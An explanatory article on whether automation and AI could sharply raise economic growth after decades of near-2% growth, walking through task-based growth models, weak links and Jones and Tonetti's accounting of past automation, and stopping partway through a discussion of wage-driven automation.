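# Can automation speed up economic growth sharply after decades of ordinary growth?

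## What does it mean for growth to accelerate, and why is the question hard?

Economic growth is the increase over time in what an economy produces. In the United States, production per person has risen by about 2% a year since 1870, while electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet spread through the economy. Many of these technologies automated work that people used to do, so large-scale automation has long occurred alongside steady growth. Some economists still argue that further automation, especially by artificial intelligence (AI), could push growth far above 2%. In some of their models, the acceleration starts so slowly that its first decades look much like the past.

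A central example is the model that the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) and fitted to US data from 1950 onwards. The paper is still a draft, and its numbers have changed between versions.

### Growth rates, steady and rising

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces for final use in a year, adjusted for changes in prices. GDP divided by population is GDP per person, which economists also call income per person because every sale is income to somebody. The growth rate is the percentage change in income per person over a year. Income doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth and in a little over seven years at 10%.

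Economists say that growth accelerates when the percentage growth rate rises. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, so the yearly gain in dollars keeps increasing (2% of $50,000 is $1,000, and 2% of $100,000 is $2,000), but this does not count as acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, growth at a constant rate is a straight line and accelerating growth bends upwards. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) gives the example of robots that build robots and also improve, so that their number doubles in one year, triples in the next, and so on. In the extreme case, called explosive growth, the rate rises without limit and income in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. Real income cannot become infinite, so something the model leaves out would have to slow growth before then.

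A higher growth rate can also be temporary. Productivity grew faster while the light bulb was spreading. Once nearly everyone had one, output per hour stayed higher but no longer rose faster than before. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use this example to distinguish inventions that raise the level of output from those with a longer-lived effect on its growth. An invention that lifts income by 10% over a decade adds about one percentage point to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards.

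### The American record and what it might mean

In *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), Jones put US income per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014 (in 2009 dollars), a nearly 17-fold rise. On a logarithmic scale, the series stays close to a straight line with a slope of 2% a year, though growth varied between periods. It averaged 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23% from 1929 to 2007. Within that later period, it averaged 2.50% from 1950 to 1973 and 1.82% over the following two decades. Income fell by nearly 20% in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 it was passing its earlier peak. More recently, growth in output per hour of work has slowed, from 2.3% a year between 1947 and 2007 to 1.6% since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank.

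Growth has not been steady over longer periods. For Western Europe and the United States together, Jones reports that income per person grew 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94% between 1900 and 2006. The growth rate has risen several-fold at least once, around the Industrial Revolution, so 150 years of steady growth are a weak basis for calling 2% a law.

The straight line's implications for technology are less clear. New technology, however impressive, may not change the long-run growth rate. Computing is the usual example. Jones observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer today holds 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. On this view, something other than the latest technology sets the growth rate. A common candidate is the number of people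 looking for new ideas, which in the long run can grow only as fast as the population.

The other possibility is that growth would have fallen without the great inventions. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones argued that ideas get harder to find, and that an economy with only the steam engine, or only electricity, would soon have run into diminishing returns. In his view, each big invention made up for the declining contribution of the one before. According to the blog Conversable Economist, too, the extraordinary run of inventions since 1870 may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%. AI could be the next such invention, sustaining growth at its usual rate for another few decades.

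Some figures fit this second account. According to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2018), electricity and the internal combustion engine together produced 30% of US productivity growth between 1899 and 1941, and information technology has produced more than half of it since the late 20th century. But these shares of actual growth do not show how fast the economy would have grown without the inventions, because the engineers and the money would have gone into something else. The income series cannot show which account is right either, since both imply the same straight line. Jones ran into this ambiguity during his talk. He first said that "none of those things raised the growth rate" and then made the safer claim that none of them caused a departure from the 2% line.

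Which account is right affects how technology could raise future growth. If population growth sets the long-run growth rate, a technology can raise that rate only by making the production of ideas depend less on the number of people, for example by doing the research itself. If growth depends on a steady supply of great inventions, anything that makes them arrive faster should raise it. Growth could accelerate under either account, and the acceleration would come from automating the search for ideas.

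### Capital, labour and productivity

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour, which is the hours people work, and capital, which is machines, buildings, software and other lasting equipment. The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital; the rest, mostly wages, is the labour share. In the US private business sector, the capital share averaged 0.35 between 1950 and 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti (version of 29 March 2026). Trammell and Korinek write that economists since the 1950s have built growth theory on two regularities, constant growth in income per person and a roughly constant labour share. The shares still vary, and Jones and Tonetti report that the capital share rose from 0.33 in 2000 to 0.42 in 2023.

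Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that more capital and more labour do not explain. To calculate it, economists weight the growth of each input by its share of income, then subtract the total from output growth. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%. With a capital share of 0.35, the inputs account for 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.7 percentage points, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. That remainder includes better technology and everything else that nobody has measured separately, such as better or worse management.

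For US private business, Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) report TFP growth of 1.2% a year since 1950. The figure in Jones's 2015 survey is 2.0%, out of 2.5% growth in output per hour. The survey's figure is higher largely because it includes growth from the extra machines a country buys as higher productivity makes it richer. Dividing 1.2% by the labour share of 0.65 adds roughly the same effect and gives about 1.8%.

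### Tasks and automation

Automation changes who or what does a particular piece of work, and the categories of capital and labour are too coarse to show this. Task models therefore describe production as a list of tasks, and either workers or machines can do each one. On a grain farm, the tasks include tilling the soil, planting the seed, harvesting and threshing the grain, and hauling it to a buyer. These tasks stay the same for centuries while the methods change. Farmers once tilled by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. They also once threshed by hand, but one combine harvester now does the work of dozens of people.

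In these models, automation means switching a task from workers to machines. A firm automates a task when using a machine becomes cheaper than using workers, which can happen because machines improve, their price falls or wages rise. The automated share, β, is the fraction of all tasks that machines do. The automation rate, x, is the fraction of the tasks people still do that switches to machines in a year. If machines do 40 of a farm's 100 tasks, β is 40%, and at an automation rate of 2%, 1.2 of the other 60 tasks switch to machines in the next year. When people do only ten tasks, the same rate switches 0.2 of a task in a year.

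### When one task can make up for another

How much an automated task adds to total output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Reduce the farm to two tasks of equal importance, harvesting and hauling, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be the amounts of each. The standard formula for total output is

Y = [½·Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

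which becomes the square root of Y₁ × Y₂ when σ is exactly 1. Set both tasks, and so total output, to 1. Then let machines multiply the harvesting while hauling stays as it was.

| σ | Output with 10 times the harvesting | Output with 100 times | Output with unlimited harvesting | Harvesting's share of income at 10 times (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | unlimited | 76% |
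| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | unlimited | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.5% |

With σ above 1, plentiful harvesting largely makes up for scarce hauling, and unlimited progress in a single task is enough for unlimited output. The same holds at 1, though output grows more slowly. Below 1, every task is essential. Grain that nobody can haul is worth little, so the amount of hauling limits output, and most of the gain from extra harvesting comes early. At σ = 0.5, raising harvesting from ten times its original level to infinity adds only a tenth to output. The price of harvesting also falls faster than its quantity rises, so nearly all the farm's income ends up with the haulers.

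Economists call such slow, essential tasks weak links, or bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in the 29 March 2026 version of their paper, which makes the weak links very restrictive. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how long humans will continue to do these tasks.

### The question

The question is whether automation can sharply raise economic growth after decades of ordinary growth. A sharp rise means that the growth rate increases several-fold, and ordinary growth means that growth and income both stay close to the old trend for 20 to 40 years. In the San Francisco talk, Jones used a jump from 2% to 10% as a thought experiment. The fastest simulation in Jones's slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (1 May 2026) has growth of 13% in 2040, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written in reply to Jones, puts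 it at 30% or more by then.

"Close" has to allow for the fact that past growth was uneven. An economy growing at 2.5% would be growing no faster than the United States did on average between 1950 and 1973, and in the slower of the two simulations that Jones and Tonetti ran for the version of 29 March 2026, growth reaches 2.5% only in 2075. Much of the difficulty is that twenty or thirty years of ordinary growth would be consistent both with growth never accelerating and with the early part of a slow acceleration.

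Growth can stay ordinary for decades and then rise sharply without any change in the rule that governs it. Suppose growth starts at 2% a year, and each year the rate rises by one hundredth of its current value, to 2.02%, then 2.04%, and so on. After 30 years growth is 2.7%, and income is only about 10% higher than it would have been with steady 2% growth. After 160 years growth is almost 10%.

Weak links are an economic reason to expect such a slow start. On the two-task farm with σ at 0.5, perfect harvesting machines can at most double output, and after that the farm grows only as fast as its haulers improve. If machines then take over the hauling too and keep improving, output can grow past that limit. In an economy with thousands of tasks, automating a task adds little at first, while many slow tasks remain, but a lot once few are left. If automation also speeds up the invention of new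 machines, they take over the remaining tasks faster and faster. Such an economy could automate most of its work over several decades with growth near 2%, then grow several times as fast once machines took over the rest.

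## Why has a century of automation left growth near 2%?

The simplest task model implies that automation should have raised growth a great deal by now. Joseph Zeira published it in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), and Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, take a stripped-down version as their starting point. One unit of labour produces one unit of a task. Once somebody has invented a machine for the task, one unit of capital can do the same job. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, and total output is

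Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α),

where K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology, and α is the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. With σ at 1, every task keeps a fixed share of spending whatever happens to its price, so α is also the capital share.

If A grows at a rate g, output per person eventually grows at the faster rate g/(1 − α), because higher income also pays for more machines. Automation raises α, the share of tasks machines do, and so raises long-run growth. If g is 1.33% a year, long-run growth is 2% when machines do a third of the tasks and 4% when they do two thirds.

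Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Under Zeira's formula, that increase would have raised long-run growth from 2% to 7% and the capital share from 33% to 81%. In fact, growth stayed near 2%, and the capital share rose from 35% to 42%.

### Fewer tasks for people

Aghion and colleagues change one assumption. They set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. If firms divide their capital evenly among the automated tasks and their labour evenly among the rest, each automated task gets K/β of capital, each human task gets L/(1−β) of labour, and output is

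Y = [β·(K/β)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Suppose a farm has 100 tasks, 60 workers and 280 machines. Machines do 40 of the tasks, with seven machines on each, and workers do the other 60, with one worker on each. If machines take over 30 more tasks, there are two workers for each of the 30 tasks still done by people and four machines for each of the 70 automated ones. The workers' tasks had been limiting the harvest, so doubling the labour on those that remain raises it, while spreading the machines more thinly lowers it only slightly.

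Automation therefore acts like having more workers and fewer machines. Economists call it labour-augmenting and capital-depleting. This effect depends on σ being below 1 and on machines being plentiful. In this set-up, automating a task raises output only if each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour.

The size of the effect follows from the formula. Automation multiplies the effective quantity of labour by

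(1/(1−β))^(1/(1−σ)).

At σ = 0.3, halving the number of human tasks multiplies effective labour by about 2.7. Each remaining task gets twice the labour, which contributes a factor of two, and the rest comes from having fewer scarce tasks to hold back the total. If tasks are automated at a rate of x a year, effective labour grows at x/(1−σ) a year. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, that is about 2.4%.

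That growth rate does not depend on the automated share β, so a long wave of automation can leave growth constant. If 1.7% of the tasks people still do are automated each year, about 1.1 tasks in every 100 are automated in a year when people do 67 of them, and only 0.3 when people do 19. But automating one task out of 67 frees one sixty-seventh of the workforce for other work, while automating one out of 19 frees one nineteenth. The share of the workforce freed each year therefore stays at 1.7%.

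Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy that starts with no automation, and choose the automation rate so that effective labour grows by 2% a year. GDP growth settles at a steady rate. The automated share approaches 100%, yet the capital share rises only to about a third and stays there.

Two opposing forces act on the capital share. Each newly automated task moves some income from workers to the owners of machines. At the same time, capital accumulates and the automated tasks become cheaper, so their share of income shrinks, as harvesting's did on the two-task farm. William Baumol described this second force, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth take up more of it. In the simulation the two forces balance, and workers keep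 about two thirds of income even as the fraction of tasks they do approaches zero.

This balance requires fairly special conditions. If automation runs too fast relative to investment, the capital share rises to 100% instead. A more serious problem is that the simulation includes no technical progress other than automation, so a tractor, for example, never improves. With other technical progress, a stable capital share doesn't guarantee stable growth. When Aghion and colleagues let general technology improve by 2% a year and automate tasks at just the pace that keeps the capital share constant, the growth rate rises for 150 years, until they stop the automation.

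Their third simulation comes closer to recent American data because it can produce a high capital share together with slow growth. In it, thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years of none while technology improves by 0.4% a year. They call the resemblance superficial, and changing the parameters gives a wide range of other outcomes.

### Better machines and new tasks

*A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024), by Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu, allows for machines that get better at the tasks they already do. (Benjamin Jones also worked on the 2019 paper with Aghion; he is not the Charles Jones who wrote with Tonetti.) These improvements make the output of those tasks cheaper and lower the capital share, while automating more tasks raises it. When the two effects cancel, growth and income shares can stay constant, which economists call a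 balanced growth path, even though people still do many of the tasks.

The cancellation matters for growth as well as for income shares. On a balanced path, a constant fraction of output goes into new machines, so the stock of machines grows as fast as output. The number of workers grows more slowly, and technical progress has to make up exactly that difference, so it must act, on balance, like an increase in labour. Better machines alone act like an increase in capital, but automation can offset the improvement by spreading capital over more tasks.

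American data roughly fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) calculate that between 1950 and 2023 the effectiveness of labour in private business rose by 2.3% a year while the effectiveness of capital fell by 1.0% a year. Alwyn Young found a similar decline in 2025 and suggested that a task model might explain it. Because machines improved over those seventy years, something else probably lowered the figure for capital, and spreading machines over many more tasks would have that effect.

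Automation and Baumol's effect do not have to cancel out. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, builds on Jones and Liu's model but lets automation depend on data. In this model, automation outweighs Baumol's effect when tasks are complements or only weak substitutes. The capital share keeps rising, and in the limit machines do everything. Whether a task model yields steady growth thus depends on its assumptions about how new automation comes about.

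Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a different explanation in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, research can either automate old tasks or create new ones for people. If both happen at the same pace, the automated share of tasks need not rise. For example, machines take over typing while people start to design websites, and the capital share and the growth rate stay the same. On this view, Zeira's model fails because it holds the list of tasks fixed, while Aghion and colleagues think it fails because it makes tasks too easy to substitute for one another.

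Jones and Tonetti also keep the list of tasks fixed. They acknowledge that nobody in the distant past had to "repair the computer" or "enter data into a spreadsheet", but treat these as new methods for old tasks, as the tractor was for tilling. Their theoretical reason is that when every task is essential, each added task is another potential weak link, so new tasks could easily lower output. They also tried a version with new goods that require new tasks, and report that it gives many of the same predictions but is much more complicated.

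Their data cannot show which account is right, because they asked only for tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today. Machines could have taken over most of those tasks under either account. Distinguishing the two would require measuring the automated share of a list that includes new tasks as they appear.

### What machines contributed after 1950

How much of past growth came from automation depends on whether one counts only the switch from workers to machines or also the later improvements in those machines. Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) begin by counting only the switch, which adds nothing to growth because a firm makes it at the moment when machines become as cheap as workers. Suppose threshing a field by hand costs $100 and a machine could do it for $130, but the cost of using the machine falls by 5% a year. After five years it reaches $100, and the farm switches but saves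 nothing at first. Ten years later the machine does the job for $60, while threshing by hand would still cost $100, or more if wages have risen. The whole saving comes from improvements in the machine after the switch.

The same result holds for the whole economy. With the labour share at 0.65, concentrating labour on fewer tasks adds about 0.65 × 2.4, or 1.6 percentage points, to TFP growth each year, while spreading capital over more tasks subtracts the same amount. This assumes that costs change smoothly. If an invention is already much cheaper than a worker when it arrives, switching to it brings an immediate gain, as happens in the simulations of Aghion and colleagues.

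Since the switch itself adds nothing, TFP growth has only two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × gap.

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus growth from anything that raises productivity on all tasks at once, such as better products or management. The gap is the rate at which machines improve at their tasks minus the rate at which people improve at theirs. It adds to growth only in proportion to the capital share, because only tasks done by machines benefit.

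To find the baseline, Jones and Tonetti start from the 2.3% annual growth in the effectiveness of labour. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks contributes x/(1−σ), which they put at 2.4%. This leaves −0.1% a year for people getting better and all other sources. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the difference of 1.3 points must have come from machines. Dividing by the capital share of 0.35 gives a gap of at least 3.6 points a year (3.7 from these rounded inputs).

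The baseline can be about zero despite seven decades of rising education because the official data already count a better-educated worker as more labour, so education does not show up in TFP. The model also counts a spreadsheet's arithmetic as the machine's work. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than a graduate of 1950 at inverting a matrix or writing an essay without a computer. The baseline is also a sum, so people may have improved while something else got worse. For their simulations, they assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and that the other sources initially subtract 0.6%.

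Their second measure of automation's contribution estimates what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines and people kept improving at their historical rates on the tasks they already did. Machine-made output would have become steadily cheaper, and with σ below 1, the capital share would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing by 2023. The actual share that year was 42%. The fast improvement of machines would therefore have applied to a shrinking part of the economy. In the paper's 29 March 2026 version, TFP growth loses 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points, or 87% before rounding.

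Automation accounts for none of TFP growth if one counts only the moment a task switches from people to machines, but for most of it if one includes the machines' later improvement. Jones and Tonetti compare this with the contribution of new firms, which is small if one counts only Google's first year but large if one includes everything the company did afterwards.

The losses are smaller in single industries. Freezing automation in 1987 removes 57% of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and in software, and 20% in computer manufacturing (all from the March version). These losses are smaller mainly because the later start gives machines only thirty years to become cheap. In computer manufacturing, the baseline may also be as high as 9.0 of the 12.8 points of TFP growth, so most of the growth may not have come from machines replacing workers in the factories. Agriculture loses only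 28% even though the freeze starts in 1950. Capital already earns a large share of income there, and the gap between machines and people is the smallest of any sector, at 3.2 points.

The 87% is an accounting result, not a forecast of how history would have gone. Engineers unable to automate new tasks would have worked on something else, perhaps better tools for workers. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that research would probably have shifted. If it had, the baseline would have been higher and the loss smaller.

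### Asking a language model about 1950

Most of the inputs to this calculation are official statistics, but the automation rate is not, because no agency records which tasks machines did in 1950. Jones and Tonetti call their estimate of it a "heroic measurement". They considered hiring research assistants to go through the historical literature, but instead used OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches for sources before it writes an answer.

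They first asked the model to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector. Every task had to be something that people could do in principle, including tasks that machines now do entirely, such as painting cars. Examples for the car industry were engine assembly and windscreen installation, and management also counted. In a second query, the model marked each task at ten-year intervals as automated, not automated or partly automated, with a percentage. The automated share is the simple average of these marks. It needs no weights for importance, because the equations include a task's importance in the productivity of the workers or machines that do it.

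The table below gives the results for private business from the 29 March 2026 version. The rates in the third column are derived from the shares in the second.

| Year | Automated share of tasks | Average automation rate since the previous date | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | – | 35% |
| 1975 | 55% | 1.6% a year | 33% |
| 2000 | 72% | 1.9% a year | 33% |
| 2023 | 81% | 1.7% a year | 42% |

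The rate barely changed in 73 years, as the balanced path of Aghion and colleagues requires. If these figures are right, they explain much of the steady growth.

These figures may be unreliable. A language model's estimate of the state of retail in 1957 depends on what people happened to write down. It also depends on what counts as one task. If "bookkeeping" is split into ten tasks, most of them automated, the average changes although nothing in the economy has. Jones and Tonetti's slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (9 January 2026) list Google's Gemini as a check on ChatGPT, but a second language model was trained on much the same material. In the version of 15 January 2026, Jones and Tonetti warned that this estimate was the main weakness in their results. They plan to repeat the queries many times to see how much the answers vary, which would expose random error but not a bias that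 every answer shares.

In Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, the economist Robin Hanson describes an older study he did with Keller Scholl of all US jobs between 1999 and 2019. They found no net change in the overall level of automation, while Jones and Tonetti's automated share rose by several points over the same period. Both results can be true, because Hanson and Scholl studied jobs that people held, and a task that machines take over completely may disappear from those jobs. Still, their study does not support a steady rate near 2%.

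### The assumption about costly tasks

The accounting also depends on how much labour automating each task frees, which can't be worked out from the share of tasks automated. Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate use, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks people still do, so the 3.6-point gap is a minimum. If newly automated tasks used more labour than average, automation concentrated workers even more on the remaining tasks, the baseline was lower, and machines must have contributed more.

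They defend the assumption by citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Humans evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to do long calculations. Tasks that people do badly take many hours of labour, which makes them expensive. If machines are good at those tasks, firms have two reasons to automate them early.

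The argument is plausible for calculation but less obviously so for other tasks. Firms may also automate a task because it is simple and repetitive, even if it takes few hours. If newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average remaining task, concentration would add 1.2 points a year to the effectiveness of labour instead of 2.4. Halving the automation rate would have the same effect on the gap. Jones and Tonetti note that future research could test the assumption, since the hours and costs it concerns are observable in principle.

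Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the paper "very reasonable" as a way to measure how much past growth came from automation, and mainly criticizes its forecasts. But he also questions how the model treats workers and machines as perfect substitutes within each task, so that one or the other does it. Many people use machines as aids. A surgeon with a better scanner is better at the same task, but the accounting doesn't naturally capture that improvement unless it splits the surgeon's work into scanning and cutting tasks. The automated share then depends partly on how finely it splits the work.

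### How much the result depends on its inputs

Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) repeat the calculation for private business with other values of σ and with half the automation rate. In the table below, the second column is x/(1−σ) and the last two are lower bounds.

| Assumption | Growth in labour's effectiveness from concentration | Baseline, at most | Gap between machines and people | TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 |
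|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.3, x = 1.7% | 2.4% | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.1, x = 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.5, x = 1.7% | 3.4% | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, x halved | 1.2% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |

A loss of 134% means that productivity would have fallen without new automation. A higher σ makes automation look more important, because it increases the boost to labour from each switch and leaves less growth to attribute to the baseline. A lower σ, which means more restrictive weak links, therefore reduces the share of past growth that the method attributes to automation.

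The choice of σ also explains most of the changes in the paper's headline results. Jones and Tonetti used 0.5 in the slides of 9 January 2026 and reported the 6.2-point gap and the 134% loss as their main results. In the version of 15 January, they reported a gap of at least 5 points across sectors and wrote that freezing automation would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised their 12 February talk as attributing "around half" of past growth to automation. That probably refers to the typical industry, for which the January slides gave a loss of 40% to 70%. Jones and Tonetti lowered σ to 0.3 in the version of 29 March. Bayesian Investor quotes a σ of 0.2 in July, so the paper may have changed again.

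Across this range of σ, automation accounts for more than half of TFP growth in private business. Halving the automation rate weakens the result far more. The gap almost vanishes, which would mean that machines improved at their tasks hardly any faster than people did at theirs. The March version doesn't report the corresponding loss, but the method implies that it is at most the capital share of 0.35 times the gap of 0.1, which is less than 0.04 points a year, or about 3% of TFP growth. In software, the gap is −1.0 points. With σ at 0.5, as in the January slides, halving the rate still left a gap of 1.2 points and a loss of 45%, so it takes both a low σ and a low automation rate to remove the result.

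Halving the rate corresponds to an automated share of about 64% in 2023 instead of 81%, if the 1950 figure is right. An error of 17 points would be large, but not absurd for a number based on a language model's estimates for about a hundred tasks, some of them partly automated. An assumption about costly tasks that was wrong by a factor of two would distort the result as much, even if every automated share were correct.

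By this accounting, automation produced most of the productivity growth since 1950 if machines took over the remaining human tasks at about 1.7% a year and those tasks were at least as costly as the average. Its steady pace would then help explain why growth was steady. If the true rate was half as high, most of the growth came from other sources, which this method does not identify.

Even the favourable case leaves the automation rate unexplained. Aghion and colleagues assume a constant rate, and Jones and Tonetti measure one in their accounting. Neither team explains why machines took over nearly the same fraction of the remaining work every year for seven decades, even as the transistor and the internet arrived, or why this should continue.

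## How can automation come to feed itself?

A model has to include firms' reasons for automating to explain why the automation rate has been so steady. In models that include them, known as models of endogenous automation, the rate depends on costs and inventions, so automation in one decade can make more automation worthwhile in the next.

### When a firm switches a task

A firm gives a task to a worker or a machine, depending on which costs less per unit produced. Suppose a machine costs $15 an hour and makes 4 units an hour, while a worker costs $30 and makes 10. The machine costs half as much per hour, but each unit it makes costs $3.75, compared with $3.00 for the worker, so the worker keeps the task.

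Let M(i) be the hourly output of a machine at task i, H(i) that of a worker, r the hourly cost of the machine and w the wage. The firm uses the machine when

M(i)/H(i) ≥ r/w.

In the example, the left side is 4/10, or 0.4, and the right side is 15/30, or 0.5, so the machine's relative productivity has to rise by a quarter before the firm switches. Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) estimate that machines in private business gain an average of 3.6% a year on workers. At that rate, the firm would switch after about six years.

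Wages usually rise in the meantime. If they rise by 2% a year relative to the cost of capital, the switch comes after about four years, when either method costs about $3.25 a unit. Even if the machine never improved, rising wages would bring the switch in about 11 years. Economic growth can therefore cause automation without any new invention, because a growing economy can add machines faster than it can add workers, which makes labour relatively expensive.

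### From ideas to machines and back

Jones and Tonetti took the improvement of machines as given in their historical accounting, but made it depend on research in their simulations of the future. The values below come from the 29 March 2026 version of their paper. They issued a newer version as an NBER working paper on 23 November 2026.

Their model has a stock of ideas, Q, which grows according to an idea production function:

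yearly increase in Q = q·R^λ·Q^φ.

Here R is research spending, a fixed fraction of GDP, and q is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra research adds, and φ describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2, following 2020 work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. With these values, doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas, but doubling the stock of ideas cuts the flow to a quarter if spending stays the same. For the stock to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, research spending has to rise eightfold each time the stock doubles. When total GDP grows 3% a year (2% per person and 1% from population), research spending does too, which is enough for the stock of ideas to grow 1% a year.

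Ideas make both machines and people more productive:

M(i) = Q^θₖ·f(i) and H = Q^θₗ.

The function f(i) describes how well suited machines are to each task. The exponent θₖ is 4.13 and θₗ is 0.5, so 1% more ideas makes machines about 4.1% more productive at every task and people about 0.5% more productive. The difference is the 3.6-point gap from the historical accounting. In the faster of the two simulations, θₖ is 9.96, which reproduces the 9.5-point gap in computer manufacturing.

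These equations form a loop, which Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel. New ideas improve machines at every task, including those where machines were slightly too expensive to use. Firms then automate those tasks, workers concentrate on the rest, and output grows faster because improving machines do more of the work. A fifth of output goes into new capital and another fixed share goes into research, which produces more ideas. The extra capital also raises wages relative to the cost of machines, which gives firms a second reason to automate.

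Growth accelerates only if the feedback loop is strong enough. Suppose output rises by 1% for some outside reason. Research spending also rises by 1%, but the stock of ideas eventually rises by only a third of a percent because new ideas get harder to find. Machines become about 1.4% more productive and people about 0.2%. Each round of the loop is larger than the last if these gains raise output by more than the original 1%, and smaller if they raise it by less. Φ, the model's dynamic increasing returns, measures the loop's strength.

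The loop depends on the assumption that research uses ordinary output. A laboratory in this model buys the same mix of goods as everyone else, so automating car production and haulage automates research to the same degree. The model gives research no tasks of its own that could be automated earlier or later than the rest, so it leaves out AI systems that do AI research. In most older models, research depends on the number of researchers, so extra output does not by itself produce extra ideas.

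### How hard the remaining tasks are

The function f(i) ranks tasks from i = 0, where machines have the greatest advantage, to i = 1, where they have the least. This part of the model makes people equally productive at every task, so f alone sets the order in which firms automate. Its formula is

f(i) = (1−i)^μ / (1 + μ₀·(1−i)^μ) + f̄.

Jones and Tonetti (29 March 2026) choose μ = 3.46 and μ₀ = 3.93 so that the model roughly reproduces the automated share and the capital share in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023. In the switching condition, the machines' cost advantage is M/H multiplied by w/r. It rises when machines improve faster than people and when wages rise faster than the cost of capital. To show what the chosen values imply, the table uses the formula with f̄ at zero to calculate how far the cost advantage has to rise above its 1950 level before machines do a given share of the tasks.

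| Automated share of tasks | Required cost advantage (1950 = 1) |
|---|---|
| 33% (1950) | 1 |
| 55% (1975) | 2.5 |
| 72% (2000) | 11 |
| 81% (2023) | 40 |
| 90% | 360 |
| 95% | 4,000 |

Near the top of the range, machines' cost advantage must rise elevenfold to halve the tasks left to people. This may explain why the automation rate is steady. If the advantage grows at a constant percentage rate and each halving takes the same elevenfold rise, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks switches to machines every year. Machines gain 3.6% a year on people, and wages gain 2% a year on the cost of capital. An elevenfold rise is 3.46 doublings, so the predicted automation rate is (3.6 + 2)/3.46, or 1.6% a year, close to the measured 1.7%.

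The agreement is weak evidence for the model, since Jones and Tonetti chose the curve to fit those same automated shares. But the formula implies that the automation rate can change. If faster growth of ideas and capital made the cost advantage grow 7% a year instead of 5.6%, the automation rate would rise to 2.0%.

The last two rows of the table extrapolate a curve fitted between 33% and 81%, and a curve with the same shape up to 2023 could be much flatter or steeper afterwards. The long-run outcome depends on the constant f̄. If it is above zero, machines eventually become cheaper than people at every task. If it is zero, the automated share approaches 100% without reaching it, and if it is below zero, people always keep some tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate all three cases because they cannot determine from the historical record which one is right.

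In the slower simulation, automation feeds itself from the first year, and the early decades look ordinary only because this loop has added little so far. Some of the early acceleration comes from the fading of a separate drag on productivity growth. "Other" sources at first subtract 0.6 points a year, and this drag shrinks slowly to zero. Its disappearance eventually adds slightly more to growth than the whole rise from 2.0% to 2.5% by 2075. How much of that rise comes from automation feeding itself therefore depends partly on how quickly the drag fades.

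### Rising wages as the engine

Automation can also start to spread without machines getting any better. Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, model an economy that makes a growing number of products. Workers with and without a college education make each product, and once a firm has automated its product, machines can replace the less educated workers. Machines always cost the same and never improve at a given job. In the simplest case, set out in an online appendix, an automated firm starts using machines when the wage of less educated workers passes a fixed level, which is the same switching condition as before except that only the wage changes.

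A firm has to pay for research into automating its product before it can use machines. Only educated workers can do research, and they can also invent new products. A new product always starts out unautomated. The reasoning is that people handle unfamiliar work better, and machines can take over once the work becomes routine.

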